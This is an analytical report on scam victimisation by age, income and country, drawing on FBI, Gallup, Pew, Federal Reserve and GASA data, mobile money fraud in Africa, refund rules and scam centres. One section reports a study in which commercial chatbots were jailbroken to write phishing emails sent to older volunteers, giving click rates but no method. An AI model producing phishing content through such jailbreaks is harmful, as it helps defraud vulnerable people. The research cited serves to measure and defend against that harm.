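Unfamiliarity with technology explains why older people fall victim to some scams better than it explains how much they lose. Older adults were 324% more likely than younger ones to report losing money to a tech-support scam, in which a caller or pop-up message claims that the victim's computer has a problem. They also filed 46% of complaints to the FBI about cryptocurrency ATMs, machines that turn cash into cryptocurrency, and bore 66% of the losses. But the age gap in losses per complaint is smaller for tech-support scams than for the other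 scams in the table. Older people were also less likely than younger ones to report losing money to online shopping and job scams in 2024, perhaps partly because they shop online less and fewer of them are looking for work.

Older people are not generally more careless with technology. In AARP's survey, 16% of people aged 50 and over answered calls from strangers at least half the time, compared with 25% of younger adults. 40% of the older group used different passwords for different accounts, compared with 31% of the younger group. The Sawyers, the Australian couple who lost millions after clicking on an investment advert, were experienced investors. They had a lot of money to lose, and the promise of low risk suited people close to retirement.

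### Does AI fool older people more easily?

Complaints can't show whether an older person is more likely than a younger one to believe a given AI-written message or cloned voice. That takes an experiment in which both see or hear the same thing.

Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, carried out half of such an experiment. They tested phishing emails from commercial chatbots on 108 older volunteers who had agreed to take part in a study of behaviour around emails. A Reuters journalist helped recruit them from a large seniors' community in southern California and a seniors' computer club in the north of the state. Each volunteer received one to three emails, 268 in all, with a unique link that recorded clicks. Twelve people (11%) clicked on a link, which took them to a page explaining the study. With so few participants, the true rate for similar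 people could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 18%.

The study had no younger comparison group, so it provides no evidence that older people click more often. It also had no emails written by humans, so it can't show that AI made the messages more persuasive. The volunteers don't represent all older people, either. Members of a computer club are probably more comfortable with email than most people their age, and residents of a seniors' community may be less isolated. Heiding and Lermen also suspect that knowing about the study and receiving several messages within a few days made the volunteers unusually cautious. An isolated 80-year-old who rarely uses a computer might click more often than the volunteers did.

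A click is also only the first step towards a loss. One of the 12, a retired physician aged 85, told the researchers that he had recently almost lost money in a real phishing scam, but his bank had declined the transaction. An 11% click rate could lead to many losses or very few, depending on what the victims do next and whether their banks intervene.

It is even less clear how age affects people's ability to recognise cloned voices and deepfakes. Hearing often worsens with age, and a phone line removes some of the detail that might reveal a fake, so older people could well do worse. But listeners in Barrington and colleagues' experiment did little better than guessing. People seem to overrate their ability to spot fakes, since 64% of adults in AARP's survey were confident they could spot AI-driven scams.

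Older people might lose more to voice cloning because scammers try it on them more often, even if they are no worse than young people at recognising a cloned voice. In the AP-NORC poll, 21% of the over-60s who had encountered scam attempts said someone had impersonated a friend or relative, compared with 6% of those under 30. A scammer who clones a young man's voice is likely to call his grandmother, who probably has more savings than his friends.

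## Do people on low incomes carry a heavier burden?

In the United States, people on low incomes do carry a heavier burden. They lose smaller sums than richer people, but they seem to fall for scams somewhat more often, and the losses are much more likely to cause them hardship. In several surveys from other rich countries, people on high incomes fall for scams more often. None of the surveys shows whether AI has changed the gap.

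### How often poorer Americans lose money

Gallup found slightly higher victimisation rates in 2025 among lower-income adults, people of colour and people without a degree. Scammers took money from 7% of adults without a bachelor's degree, compared with 4% of those with one, and from 9% of Hispanic and 8% of Black adults, compared with 5% of White adults (Ash, 2026, *Scam Victims Report Billions Lost and Harm to Mental Health*).

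These gaps are too small to predict who will lose money. An estimated 7% of Americans without a degree lost money to a scam in 2025, compared with 6% of all Americans.

The Pew Research Center asked about losses over a lifetime. Gottfried, Park and Anderson (2025), in *Online Scams and Attacks in America Today*, surveyed 9,397 US adults between 14 and 20 April 2025, online or by phone. Pew recruits its panel by randomly sampling home addresses. Overall, 21% of adults had lost money to an online scam or attack at some point:

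| Group | Ever lost money online | Experienced three or more of six types of scam or attack |
|---|---|---|
| Lower income | 26% | 27% |
| Middle income | 20% | 20% |
| Upper income | 15% | 18% |
| Aged 18 to 29 | 26% | 24% |
| Aged 30 to 49 | 22% | 23% |
| Aged 50 to 64 | 20% | 21% |
| Aged 65 and over | 15% | 19% |
| White | 18% | 18% |
| Black | 29% | 31% |
| Hispanic | 25% | 28% |
| Asian (English speakers only) | 22% | 24% |

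The six types were fraudulent card charges, online purchases that never arrived or were counterfeit, hacked accounts, messages that tricked people into giving away personal information, ransomware and fake investments. Income made little difference to whether people had experienced at least one (72% of lower-income adults and 75% of the other two groups), but it mattered more for repeated incidents and for losing money.

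Pew compared losses from any point in people's lives with their 2023 income, so some victims counted as lower-income may have been better off when they lost the money. Young adults also tend to earn less and were more likely to report a loss, so age may explain part of the income gap.

The same difficulty affects the ethnic differences that appear repeatedly in American surveys. Axios' *Online scammers duping 20% of the U.S. adults they encounter* (2024) reports that, among people in a Consumer Reports survey who had encountered an online scam or attack, a third of Black and 30% of Hispanic respondents had lost money, compared with 13% of White respondents. But Black and Hispanic Americans are younger and poorer on average than White Americans. These comparisons don't adjust for age or income, so they can't show how much of the difference would remain between people of the same age and income.

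### Card fraud and scams follow different patterns

Surveys that combine all types of financial fraud can hide an income gap in scams. The Federal Reserve's *Economic Well-Being of U.S. Households in 2025* (2026) found that 19% of adults with family incomes under $50,000 had experienced some kind of financial fraud in the previous year, compared with 21% of those with $100,000 or more. Richer people had more credit card fraud, because more of them have credit cards, but poorer people had more fraud of other kinds, so the two differences nearly cancelled out.

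This may explain why *A Pervasive Threat* (Bera, 2025) found no income gap. The Aspen Institute study, with funding from companies including JPMorganChase and Zelle, used a survey of 3,812 US adults. People earning under $25,000 were as likely as those earning over $100,000 to report fraud or a scam in the past year, but the survey didn't separate fraud from scams.

In the official crime survey for England and Wales, people in households with incomes below £10,400 had lower odds of being fraud victims than those in households with £52,000 or more, the Office for National Statistics reported in March 2026. People with no qualifications had lower odds than graduates, and Asian people had lower odds than White people. Unlike the simple American comparisons, these results adjust for age, sex, disability, occupation and several other characteristics. But 2.4 million of the estimated 4.2 million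 incidents were bank and credit account fraud, and in 79% of all incidents the victim had no contact with the offender. The results are therefore weak evidence of who falls for a persuasive message or phone call.

The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Personal Fraud* (2025) does separate card fraud from scams. Card fraud was most common in the richest fifth of households. The report lists no significant income difference for scams, but people with a qualification beyond school were more likely to respond to a scam than people without one (3.5% compared with 2.4%), the reverse of the American pattern for education.

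Card fraud can't explain every case where richer people have higher fraud rates. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Cybercrime in Australia 2025* (2026) counts compromised bank accounts separately, yet its rate for online fraud and scams rises steadily with income. In New Zealand, people earning over $100,000 had the highest rate of being scammed in the justice ministry's crime survey, according to Newstalk ZB's *The demographic most likely to be taken in by a scam*.

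| Source | What it counts | Lower-income group | Highest-income group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | Credit card fraud | 13% | 17% |
| Federal Reserve | Other financial fraud | 10% | 7% |
| Australian Bureau of Statistics | Card fraud | 8.2% to 10% | 13% |
| Australian Institute of Criminology | Online fraud and scams | 10.0% | 15.9% |
| Newstalk ZB | Scams in New Zealand | 9% | 16% |

The institute's survey has two weaknesses as a guide to who loses money. Its 10,593 respondents came from online panels, whose members volunteer to answer surveys for rewards, rather than from a random sample. It also counts as victims people who gave a scammer personal information but no money. Only 36% of its fraud and scam victims lost money in their most recent incident, so high earners might give out details more often without losing money more often. Owners and managers of small and medium businesses,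 who may receive more fake invoices and supplier emails, had a rate of 21.4%, about twice that of other workers.

Disadvantaged Australians are not generally safer either. In the same survey, 32.2% of First Nations respondents had been victims, compared with 10.5% of other respondents. The rate was 23.0% among people with a restrictive long-term health condition, compared with 9.6% among those without one. The First Nations figure comes from only 436 people, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

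The Social Market Foundation's *Fraudemic* (2023) reports a British poll in which fraud victims between 2020 and 2023 were spread fairly evenly across household incomes, with slightly higher rates at the lowest and highest incomes. The American income gap therefore may not exist elsewhere.

### Why $500 can hurt more than $10,000

The evidence on hardship is clearer. Among scammed households earning under $80,000 a year, roughly the US median, 58% told Gallup that the scam had caused severe (28%) or moderate (30%) financial hardship, compared with 46% of all scammed households. If 50% to 60% of all scammed households were in the lower-income group, then 28% to 34% of the higher-income ones suffered such hardship. The uncertainty is considerable because the two groups together included only 472 scams, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to sampling error.

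The median loss in Gallup's survey was $500, which is more than many households can absorb. The Federal Reserve found that 61% of adults with incomes under $50,000 couldn't cover a $500 emergency from savings alone, and 40% couldn't cover $100.

Suppose a household with $200 in savings loses $500 to a scam just before the rent is due. It borrows the missing $300 through a short-term loan that costs $15 per $100 every two weeks, or $45 each time. If it needs eight weeks to repay, the fees come to $180, bringing the total loss to $680. If it can't borrow, it may pay a late fee on the rent or go without petrol and miss shifts at work. A household with $100,000 in savings could lose $10,000 and still pay every bill on time. These figures are invented, but overdraft fees give some idea of how many households have so little to spare. Among people with bank accounts, 20% of those with incomes between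 $25,000 and $50,000 had paid an overdraft fee in the previous year, compared with 6% of those with incomes of $100,000 or more.

Gallup also interviewed 20 victims or members of their households, and some described such problems. A woman in her sixties whose household already relied on food pantries lost $100 to a fake job offer. The money could have covered a month's petrol or food. A woman in her thirties paid a fake landlord $1,250 for the first month's rent and then two more months' rent, which was all the money she and her ex-husband had saved for the move. He had trusted her with his share, so she also had to face him.

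Even a full refund may come too late to prevent hardship. Among households that recovered everything, 38% still reported severe or moderate hardship. One victim living payday to payday got her money back in three days, but said that a delay that long could mean not having petrol to get to work.

Richer victims lose more in dollars, though the difference in losses is smaller than the difference in incomes. In the Federal Reserve's survey, the median loss before any refund, excluding credit card fraud, was $400 for victims with incomes under $50,000 and $600 for those with incomes of $100,000 or more. A $400 loss is 1.6% of a $25,000 annual income, while a $600 loss is 0.4% of a $150,000 income. Large losses show a similar pattern. One in ten victims in the poorer group lost at least $4,750, or 19% of a $25,000 income, while one in ten in the richer group lost at least $11,500, or 8% of a $150,000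 income.

Poorer Americans are roughly 2.4 to 3 times as likely as richer ones to suffer hardship from fraud in a given year, based on the Federal Reserve's rates for fraud other than credit card fraud (10% and 7%, respectively) and Gallup's hardship figures. This is only a rough estimate because the two surveys use different income bands and definitions. Most of the difference arises because poorer victims are more likely to suffer hardship, and a smaller part because poorer people are victims more often.

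### Why scams might succeed more often

Someone who urgently needs work, housing or credit has a reason to reply to a stranger and pay a deposit or fee. One woman in her twenties interviewed by Gallup applied for a freelance job on LinkedIn after checking the company's website and its employees' profiles. The supposed employer interviewed her only through written messages on Microsoft Teams, so she never saw or heard anyone. Another woman, in her sixties, told Gallup that the scammers had preyed on her desperation for a job. A victim of a rental scam visited the house and then filled in paperwork on what looked like a normal document-signing site.

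These accounts show that scammers exploit need, but they don't show that need raises the overall victimisation rate. An Australian Institute of Criminology survey provides some evidence against a large effect. Only 0.5% of respondents had fallen for a job scam in the previous year, and the overall rate for fraud and scams was the same for unemployed and employed people, at 12.6%. Need could plausibly raise the rate for rental and loan scams, but these surveys don't measure that.

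Payment methods probably matter more for how much people recover than for how often they pay scammers. There is evidence for each step of this argument, but none that directly links low income to lower recovery through payment methods. According to the Federal Reserve, 52% of people who experienced fraud through payment apps such as Zelle or Cash App lost money that they never got back, compared with 31% of those whose fraud involved a debit card. Credit cards offer stronger protection, and poorer people are less likely to have one. Among adults with incomes below $25,000, 21% had no bank account in their household, compared with 1% of those with incomes of $100,000 or more.

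However, the Federal Reserve doesn't report which payment methods poorer victims used. Victims who paid in cryptocurrency were the most likely to lose money for good (65% did). Their typical losses were relatively large, so this kind of fraud may do more damage to people with savings. Gallup found less difference between payment methods. Two-thirds of the victims it surveyed recovered nothing, and results were broadly similar for payment apps and cards.

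Poorer people may also have less access to good advice, such as a bank adviser they know or a friend who works in finance. There is no direct evidence that this makes scams more likely to succeed. But Bera found that poorer victims who reported a loss to an institution were more likely to feel blamed for it. The figure was 23.2% for those with household incomes under $50,000, compared with 7.1% for those with $100,000 or more. It was 28.7% for Black victims and 9.7% for White victims. Someone who expects to be blamed may not call the bank the next time a payment looks suspicious.

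People with incomes under $50,000 also made up 44.7% of those who had experienced several frauds or scams in the past year, compared with 37.7% of those who had experienced one. Poor advice after the first incident, criminals selling lists of previous victims, or the same financial need that led to the first loss could contribute to this difference.

### Does AI explain the income gap?

No source here links the income gap to AI. Gallup asked victims about AI but didn't break the answers down by income, and its sample was hardly large enough to do so. Twelve per cent of 472 scams is about 57 cases, which would leave fewer than 30 in each income group if they were divided evenly.

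*Half of Americans say scams hit daily* (2026) reports a survey by Surfshark, a company that sells security software. In it, 35% of 172 American victims said that professional-looking AI-generated photos or voices made the scam seem legitimate. High-income people were over-represented among the victims, contrary to what Gallup and Pew found. But Surfshark doesn't say whether richer or poorer victims were more likely to mention AI, and it defines income by how easily people feel they can afford things, not by what they earn.

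At least part of the American gap probably predates the widespread use of AI in scams. In a Gallup poll published in November 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release, 11% of adults with no college education said they had been scam victims in the past year, compared with 5% of graduates. Low-income households also had a higher rate than richer ones.

AI could now push the gap in either direction. It makes conversations cheaper for scammers, so people with only a few hundred dollars become worthwhile targets, which should raise the rate among poorer people. But most of the AI-related losses reported to the FBI come from investment scams, which require victims with money to invest. To see which effect is stronger, researchers would have to ask a much larger sample the same questions about AI every year and publish the answers by income.

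## Are people in countries with weak institutions hit harder?

People in poorer countries seem to lose money to scams more often than people in richer ones, and are less likely to get any of it back. They usually lose fewer dollars each time, but in several poorer countries the losses take a larger share of national income. It is much less clear that the cause is weak institutions, meaning police, courts, regulators, identity systems and banks that can't reliably stop, trace or return fraudulent payments. The main international surveys compare countries by income, which tends to go with strong institutions but is not the same thing. Their headline results also don't separate scams that used AI from the rest.

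### The same question in twelve countries

National fraud figures are hard to compare because each agency counts differently. *A Survey of Scam Exposure, Victimization, Types, Vectors, and Reporting* (Houtti, Roy and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by asking 8,369 adults in 12 countries whether they had been targeted by a scam in the past year and whether they had lost money. Seven of the countries are in Europe (the United Kingdom, France, Belgium, Sweden, Hungary, Slovakia and Romania), and the other five are Egypt, South Africa, Mexico, Indonesia and South Korea.

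In the average country, 15% of internet users had lost money. The rate was highest in South Africa, at 25%, while in South Korea it was 7%. Across the 12 countries, loss rates tended to be higher where national income per person was lower. The rank correlation was −0.73, where −1 would mean that the loss rate fell with every step up in income. Chance alone would rarely produce a correlation this strong, even with so few countries.

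Scams offering jobs, investments and other ways to make money were much more common in poorer countries (a correlation of −0.90 with income). Scammers there more often made contact through social media and messaging apps, and victims more often paid by phone. Houtti and colleagues link South Africa's many job scams to an unemployment rate of 32%.

The survey provides little evidence about the world's poorest people. None of the 12 countries is among the poorest, and everyone answered online through commercial panels. In a country where many people are offline, panel members are likely to be richer and better educated than the rest of the population.

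### A stricter count

The Global Anti-Scam Alliance (GASA), a non-profit that brings together police, banks, telecom operators and technology companies, runs a larger survey every year. Its *Global State of Scams* (2025) surveyed 46,000 members of online panels in 42 markets and found that 23% had lost money to scams in the past year. The rate was 41% in both Africa and South America, compared with 20% in Europe, and Kenya had the highest rate, at 53%. GASA produced the report with Feedzai, which sells fraud-prevention software to banks, and JPMorganChase and Mastercard contributed forewords.

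A year later the global rate had dropped to 9%, according to GASA's *Global State of Scams* (2026), which covers 58,900 adults in 42 markets. The drop reflects a change in GASA's method, described in its *Measuring What Matters*, rather than a sudden decline in scams. Respondents now choose a type of scam from a detailed list before they answer questions about losses. Anyone who reports a larger loss has to confirm it, and GASA discards contradictory answers.

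The effect was large in New Zealand, where the estimated national loss fell from about NZ$3 billion to NZ$503.5 million. News Wire's *New Zealand scam losses put at $503.5 million by Netsafe* (2026) shows how little data such totals are based on. Of 1,180 respondents, 90 had lost money. GASA scaled this up to 310,126 adults and multiplied by the average loss of NZ$1,623. The 95% confidence interval for the total runs from NZ$256 million to NZ$751 million.

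GASA's partner for the 2026 global report was Outseer, another company that sells fraud-prevention software (GASA, *Global Scams Remain Widespread*, 2026). Such companies benefit when fraud looks alarming, but the new method sharply lowered the estimates, so there is little reason to think GASA chose it to please them.

The stricter method also changed which countries stand out. The table combines figures from GASA's *State of Scams in Kenya* (2026) and the matching reports for Nigeria, South Africa, Brazil, the United States and Taiwan:

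| Country | Adults surveyed | Had a financial or data loss | Reported a scam to the authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 1,230 | 36% | 7% |
| Nigeria | 1,180 | 22% | 4% |
| South Africa | 1,280 | 19% | 6% |
| Brazil | 1,170 | 10% | 4% |
| United States | 3,110 | 9% | 4% |
| Taiwan | 1,240 | 7% | 3% |

Kenya's rate fell by about a third, from 53% to 36%, while New Zealand's fell by about two-thirds, from 23% to 8%. Kenyans were 2.3 times as likely as New Zealanders to lose money when measured by the old method, and about 4.5 times as likely when measured by the new one. Brazil's rate, by contrast, fell to 9%, the same as the American rate and the rate across 13 Asian markets, some rich and some poor. Brazil's rate must have been about 38% in 2025, since Argentina's was 44% and the average for the two countries was 41%.

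In the newest data, the high loss rates are in African countries rather than in poorer countries generally. Egypt may be an exception within Africa. GASA's *State of Scams in Africa* (2026) gives a combined loss rate of 21% for Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. If all four reports define losses in the same way, Egypt's rate must be about 10% or less.

The last column of the table suggests that African victims are less likely to tell the authorities. If the percentages all refer to the whole sample, about 20 people in Kenya and Nigeria reported a scam for every 100 who suffered a loss, compared with about 30 in South Africa and 40 or more in Brazil, the United States and Taiwan. These are not true reporting rates, because some of those who reported had lost nothing. But when Houtti and colleagues asked people directly, more people in poorer countries had wanted to report a scam but didn't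 know how. Official complaint figures therefore probably miss more of the fraud in the countries where it is most frequent.

### Dollars, victims and national income

The ranking changes again when losses are counted in money. The 2025 report has the fullest comparison:

| Country | Average loss per victim | Total losses as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | $2,511 | 1.7% |
| Belgium | $2,219 | 0.7% |
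| United States | $1,087 | 0.2% |
| Philippines | $192 | 1.0% |
| India | $176 | 1.3% |
| Sweden | $153 | 0.02% |
| Pakistan | $140 | 2.5% |

An American victim lost nearly eight times as much as a Pakistani one, but losses were more than ten times as large a share of Pakistan's economy as of the American economy. The United States loses far more in total dollars than most poorer countries because its economy is worth about $29 trillion, so even 0.2% comes to roughly $58 billion.

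These figures are rough. It seems implausible that Belgians lose 14 times as much per scam as Swedes, and the highest loss estimates, 11.3% of GDP in Nigeria and 10.9% in Kenya, are even harder to believe. If 53% of Kenyan adults lost a total of 10.9% of GDP, the average victim lost about a fifth of GDP per adult. A few exaggerated or mistyped answers could produce such a result. GASA also applies the rate it finds among internet users to all adults, including those who are never online.

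The new method should remove some of these errors, but it may also hide real losses in poor countries. GASA now discards losses larger than a household's yearly income unless the respondent reports going into debt or gives a convincing explanation. A poor Kenyan household would have to justify a $2,000 loss that would pass this check almost anywhere in Europe.

The gap in losses per victim persists in 2026. GASA's *Three in Four Europeans Hit by Scams* (2026) puts the average European loss at $2,735. EconoTimes' *GASA Survey Estimates Thailand Scam Losses at About $1.85 Billion* (2026) puts the average Thai loss at 11,951 baht, or about $336.

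### India and Kenya

Estimates of how much Indian victims lose differ by a factor of about 13. GASA's average for 2025 was $176. *Indian consumer lose more money to digital fraud than global average* (Gujarat Samachar, 2026) reports that the credit bureau TransUnion puts the figure at $2,265, which is 36% above TransUnion's global average.

GASA and TransUnion can't be describing the same victims. India's economy is worth about $4 trillion, so GASA's estimate of losses at 1.3% of GDP comes to about $52 billion. At GASA's average loss of $176, that implies nearly 300 million victims. If that many people had each lost TransUnion's average of $2,265, the total would be about $670 billion, a sixth of the economy. TransUnion's average must come from a smaller group with larger losses.

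India's official figure for cyber fraud losses is around a twentieth of GASA's estimate. The home ministry told parliament in 2025 that people had reported losing ₹22,845 crore (about $2.7 billion) in 2024, three times as much as in 2023. The official figure includes only what victims reported, and the accuracy of GASA's estimate depends on whether online panels resemble the rest of India, so the true total could be anywhere between the two.

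There are signs of improvement in India. TransUnion classed 7.1% of Indian digital transactions as suspected fraud in 2025, down from 13.1% in 2024. *Socially Engineered Financial Fraud and Scams*, a July 2026 policy brief from the non-profit Women's World Banking, cites a 61% fall in bank fraud after India's central bank introduced MuleHunter, a system that looks for mule accounts, which criminals use to receive and pass on stolen money. Neither figure shows how many people lost money to scams. Victims may not have noticed much improvement, since GSMA (2025), the trade body for mobile operators, summed up its survey of about 500 Indian adults as "More Reporting, Less Trust in Outcomes".

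Reported cybercrime incidents in Kenya rose by 67% in the first half of 2026, and mobile money fraud made up 58% of cases, according to *New Financial Scams Sweep Kenya as Authorities Watch* (Diarra, 2026). Part of the rise may reflect more reporting, but GASA's survey, which doesn't depend on official reports, also finds that Kenyans lose money unusually often.

Nobody has a good count of how much of this fraud involves AI. TechAfrica News' *Today's Bulletin* (2025) reports that deepfakes make up nearly 10% of all fraud attempts in Kenya, and that deepfake and selfie fraud had yearly increases of 269% in South Africa and 367% in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. These figures count attempts rather than victims, and the bulletin gives no case numbers for the growth rates. INTERPOL and the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) describe how criminals use AI, but INTERPOL's best-known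 figure, that AI makes fraud 4.5 times as profitable, is not specific to any region. In Brazil, some official records don't even distinguish digital from conventional fraud. Prosecutors in two states have proposed a separate registry for electronic fraud, as one of them explains in GASA's 2025 report.

### How mobile money fraud works

A Kenyan respondent told GASA about a caller who claimed to have sent him money by mistake and asked for it back, saying he needed it for a hospital bill. In this scam, the scammer usually sends a text that imitates the operator's deposit notice, then calls, sounding upset, and asks the victim to return the money. No deposit has arrived, so the victim pays from his own balance. An accomplice withdraws the cash from an agent, usually a shopkeeper who exchanges cash for mobile money, before the victim realises what has happened.

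Almost none of this requires a smartphone. AI could make the text more convincing, hold many such calls at once, or clone the voice of a relative who supposedly needs the money.

The other common method, a SIM swap, doesn't require the victim to pay. The scammer collects the victim's personal details, perhaps by posing as customer service, and persuades the phone company or one of its agents to move the victim's number to a new SIM card. The victim's phone loses its signal. The scammer then receives the security codes sent to that number, resets the PIN and empties the account. Women's World Banking reports that nearly 43% of mobile money fraud cases in Africa involve SIM swaps.

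Weak identity checks make it easier for a scammer to take over a victim's phone number, and they let him receive the money in an account registered to somebody else. Police who trace the payment then find a person who sold an identity document or never knew that the account existed. For this reason, Kenya has tightened SIM registration and linked mobile money accounts to government-verified identities, according to TechAfrica News. Tanzania blocks access to a mobile money account for a period after a SIM swap, which gives the owner time to notice that their phone has lost service.

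Agents are essential where bank branches are rare, but they create risks. A customer who can't read the menu may tell the agent her PIN. A dishonest agent can register a SIM in a false name or ignore a suspicious withdrawal. Even an honest agent may have no way to tell that the money being withdrawn is stolen.

When people share a phone, other users can see their messages and may learn their PIN, and a fraud alert may reach the wrong person. If the account is in a husband's or neighbour's name, the person who lost the money may have no right to dispute the payment.

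Simple checks can help. The Kenyan service M-Pesa now shows the recipient's registered name before a customer confirms a transfer. Requests to reverse payments fell from 12,000 a day to 4,000, according to Women's World Banking. Many of the prevented payments were probably mistakes, such as a wrong digit, so the fall doesn't mean fraud dropped by two-thirds. The check fails when a scammer has an account in a plausible name.

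### Are women at greater risk?

Women's World Banking argues in a brief that women face a distinct and greater risk of fraud, and that AI is widening the gap. It acknowledges in a footnote that the World Bank's Global Findex survey shows no observable gender difference globally once all forms of scams, fraud and abuse are included.

The case that women face a greater risk therefore depends on evidence from particular countries. In Côte d'Ivoire, 16% of women and 12% of men reported losing money to a scam. A study across Africa and South Asia found women more vulnerable to phishing, spyware and SIM swaps. Some of the other evidence concerns misconduct such as overcharging, rather than scams. In Ghana, for example, female mobile banking customers were about twice as likely to experience such misconduct.

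There is better evidence that women have fewer means of protecting themselves. In low- and middle-income countries, women are 8% less likely than men to own a phone and 12% less likely to use mobile internet, so more of them probably depend on someone else's device. Fear of fraud also causes harm that isn't included in loss figures. In one study, 62% of women who chose not to use digital financial services gave security fears as a reason. A woman who keeps her savings in cash at home won't appear in mobile money fraud statistics, even though she can't receive payments from distant customers.

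The claim about AI has little direct support. The brief acknowledges that there is little data on AI-generated attacks by gender, and relies on an estimate that 90% of the people targeted by deepfakes are women. That estimate mostly concerns non-consensual images. Criminals can use these for extortion, but the figure doesn't show that women lose more money to AI-enabled fraud.

The brief also cites a "2025 Global Fraud Index" that ranks Africa as the region least protected against fraud, with an average score of 3.8 compared with 2.8 worldwide. The index appears to be the work of Sumsub, a company that sells identity checks. The Nigerian newspaper Vanguard describes Sumsub's ranking of 112 countries, which combines fraud activity, available resources, government intervention and economic health. A poor country with a weak government therefore scores badly even if its people rarely lose money,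 so the index is unsuitable as evidence that poverty or weak government leads to fraud. It also doesn't match the surveys very closely. South Africa ranks 74th, well ahead of the most vulnerable countries, although it had the highest loss rate of the 12 countries that Houtti and colleagues studied.

### After the money has gone

To recover a payment, the victim must first notice the scam and report it. The victim's bank or mobile money operator then asks the receiving institution to freeze whatever is left. If the scammer has already moved the money, investigators must follow it from account to account, sometimes across borders. Finally, someone has to decide whether the victim gets the frozen money back and who bears the rest of the loss.

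Delay is the main obstacle to recovering stolen money. In GASA's 2025 survey, 47% of scams were over within minutes of the first contact. News Wire reports that 49% of victims in the 2026 New Zealand survey learned they had been scammed only when someone else told them. By then, the money may have passed through several accounts.

Recovery differs much more between regions than reporting does:

| Region | Victims who told their payment provider | Victims who recovered at least some money | Recovery among those who told the provider |
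|---|---|---|---|
| Oceania | 80% | 44% | 55% |
| Middle East | 85% | 42% | 49% |
| Europe | 75% | 35% | 47% |
| North America | 77% | 34% | 44% |
| Asia | 73% | 27% | 37% |
| South America | 66% | 21% | 32% |
| Africa | 70% | 20% | 29% |

If African victims had told their providers as often as victims in Oceania, but their success rate after reporting had stayed the same, 23% would have recovered something. If they had reported as often as they do now but succeeded at Oceania's rate, 38% would have. Most of the gap therefore arises after the victim reports. GSMA's *Nearly Half of Reported Scam Incidents Go Unresolved Across Southeast Asia* (2026) also points to this weakness.

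Some of the difference comes from how people pay. Credit cards, which are usually easier to dispute, accounted for 26% of payments to scammers in Oceania and 12% in Africa. Person-to-person payments accounted for 7% in Oceania and 21% in Africa. "At least some" covers anything from a few dollars to a full refund.

A few countries have rules about who must bear the loss, and Britain's are the most generous. Since October 2024, banks and payment firms have had to refund most customers whom scammers trick into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving firms splitting the cost. Firms can refuse if the customer was grossly negligent, unless that customer was vulnerable. The rule doesn't cover payments made abroad, by card or in cryptocurrency. The Payment Systems Regulator, which introduced the rule, reported that victims got back 86% of the money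 covered in the first three months.

Singapore's rule, from December 2024, is much narrower and covers only phishing in which a fake website or app captures the victim's login details. The bank pays if it failed in a specified duty, such as sending transaction alerts. If the bank met its duties but the telecom company failed to block scam texts as required, the telecom company pays. If both met their duties, the victim bears the loss. The rule doesn't cover people who are tricked into sending money to a fake investment scheme themselves, even if a convincing deepfake persuaded them.

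Australia passed a law in February 2025 that requires banks, telecom companies and digital platforms to take reasonable steps against scams once the government applies the law to their sector. Victims can seek compensation from a company that failed to take those steps, but they have no automatic right to a refund.

The United States has strong banks and courts but no general rule like Britain's. Federal law protects customers when somebody else moves their money without permission, but usually not when a scammer persuades them to send it themselves. Two-thirds of the American victims in Gallup's survey recovered nothing. This isn't directly comparable with the British 86%, which is a share of money rather than of victims and leaves out payments the rule doesn't cover. Still, the contrast suggests that a specific legal duty matters in addition to the general quality of a country's institutions.

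Poorer countries can introduce such duties too. Nigeria's central bank has increased the liability of banks and financial technology companies that fail to prevent fraudulent transactions, according to TechAfrica News. Brazil's central bank has a refund mechanism for Pix, the country's instant payment system, and has been developing a version that makes it easier to block suspicious payments and return the money. However, refund rules don't help victims who can't reach the provider or prove that the account is theirs.

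### Where the scammers work

Weak institutions can also harm people who live far away. Syndicates set up scam centres where they can bribe officials or avoid prosecution, then look for victims in richer countries. UNODC staff visited a former centre in Manila, a few hundred metres from government offices and embassies. Gil describes a logbook there that listed politicians, municipal officials and police officers whom the bosses had entertained. After the first raid, investigators had a legal deadline of about 36 hours to file charges, which was far too short to examine the evidence of a complex cybercrime.

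The workers are often victims as well. The Manila compound had a torture chamber for trafficked workers who missed their quotas. The United Nations estimates that criminals have forced hundreds of thousands of people to carry out scams, as Houtti and colleagues note, often after luring them abroad with a false job offer. Scam statistics don't include the harm to these people. Criminals force people to carry out scams outside Asia too. INTERPOL supported a Namibian operation that rescued scores of people from forced labour in fraud.

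Americans lost $10 billion in 2024 to scam operations based in South-East Asia, according to Gil. The Sawyers, the Australian couple who lost their retirement savings, were victims of the same industry. When enforcement fails in Cambodia or the Philippines, much of the resulting loss appears in American and Australian statistics. Comparing each country's institutions with its own residents' losses misses this effect.

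Scam centres often move after a raid, so stronger enforcement in one country may shift fraud to wherever enforcement is weakest rather than reduce it overall. Cambodia has set up a commission of 25 ministries, chaired by the prime minister, to coordinate its response, but a syndicate that can move its computers and workers across a border may wait in another country.

### Do weak institutions cause the losses?

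Enforcement clearly affects where scam centres can operate, but it is harder to establish whether weak institutions make a country's own residents lose money more often. Houtti and colleagues compared loss rates with income per person, not with the quality of police, courts or regulators, and many other things vary with income. People in poorer countries, for example, may have more reason to answer a job offer from a stranger, and they tend to be younger. GASA found in 2025 that younger and more educated people were more likely to lose money, and educated people are probably over-represented in online panels where internet access is limited.

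Several countries don't fit the pattern. The United Arab Emirates, a rich country, had a loss rate of 33% in 2025. Brazil's rate in 2026 was close to that of the United States. Egypt's courts and banks are no better than those in the United States, so if Egypt's loss rate is as low as the African average implies, the reason may be that Egyptians encounter fewer scams or are less willing to mention them.

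Changes within one country offer better evidence than comparisons between countries. Airtel Kenya, a mobile operator, introduced an AI system to flag suspicious messages and accounts. Financial losses on its network fell by 68.7% between September 2024 and June 2025, according to Women's World Banking, and cybercrime incidents fell by 14.3%. Without figures from a similar network that lacked the system, it is impossible to tell how much of the fall the system caused.

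A randomised study in Uganda avoids that problem, though it tested education rather than institutions. Airtel customers played games about fraud through automated phone calls, which work on basic phones. With the games, 5.7% of customers lost money to fraud, compared with 7.1% without them. Among women, the shares were 5.7% with the games and 8.3% without. The games also increased the share who reported fraud, which was 35.6% compared with 23.2% without them. Some of the risk therefore depends on what customers know, even when the police and courts stay the same.

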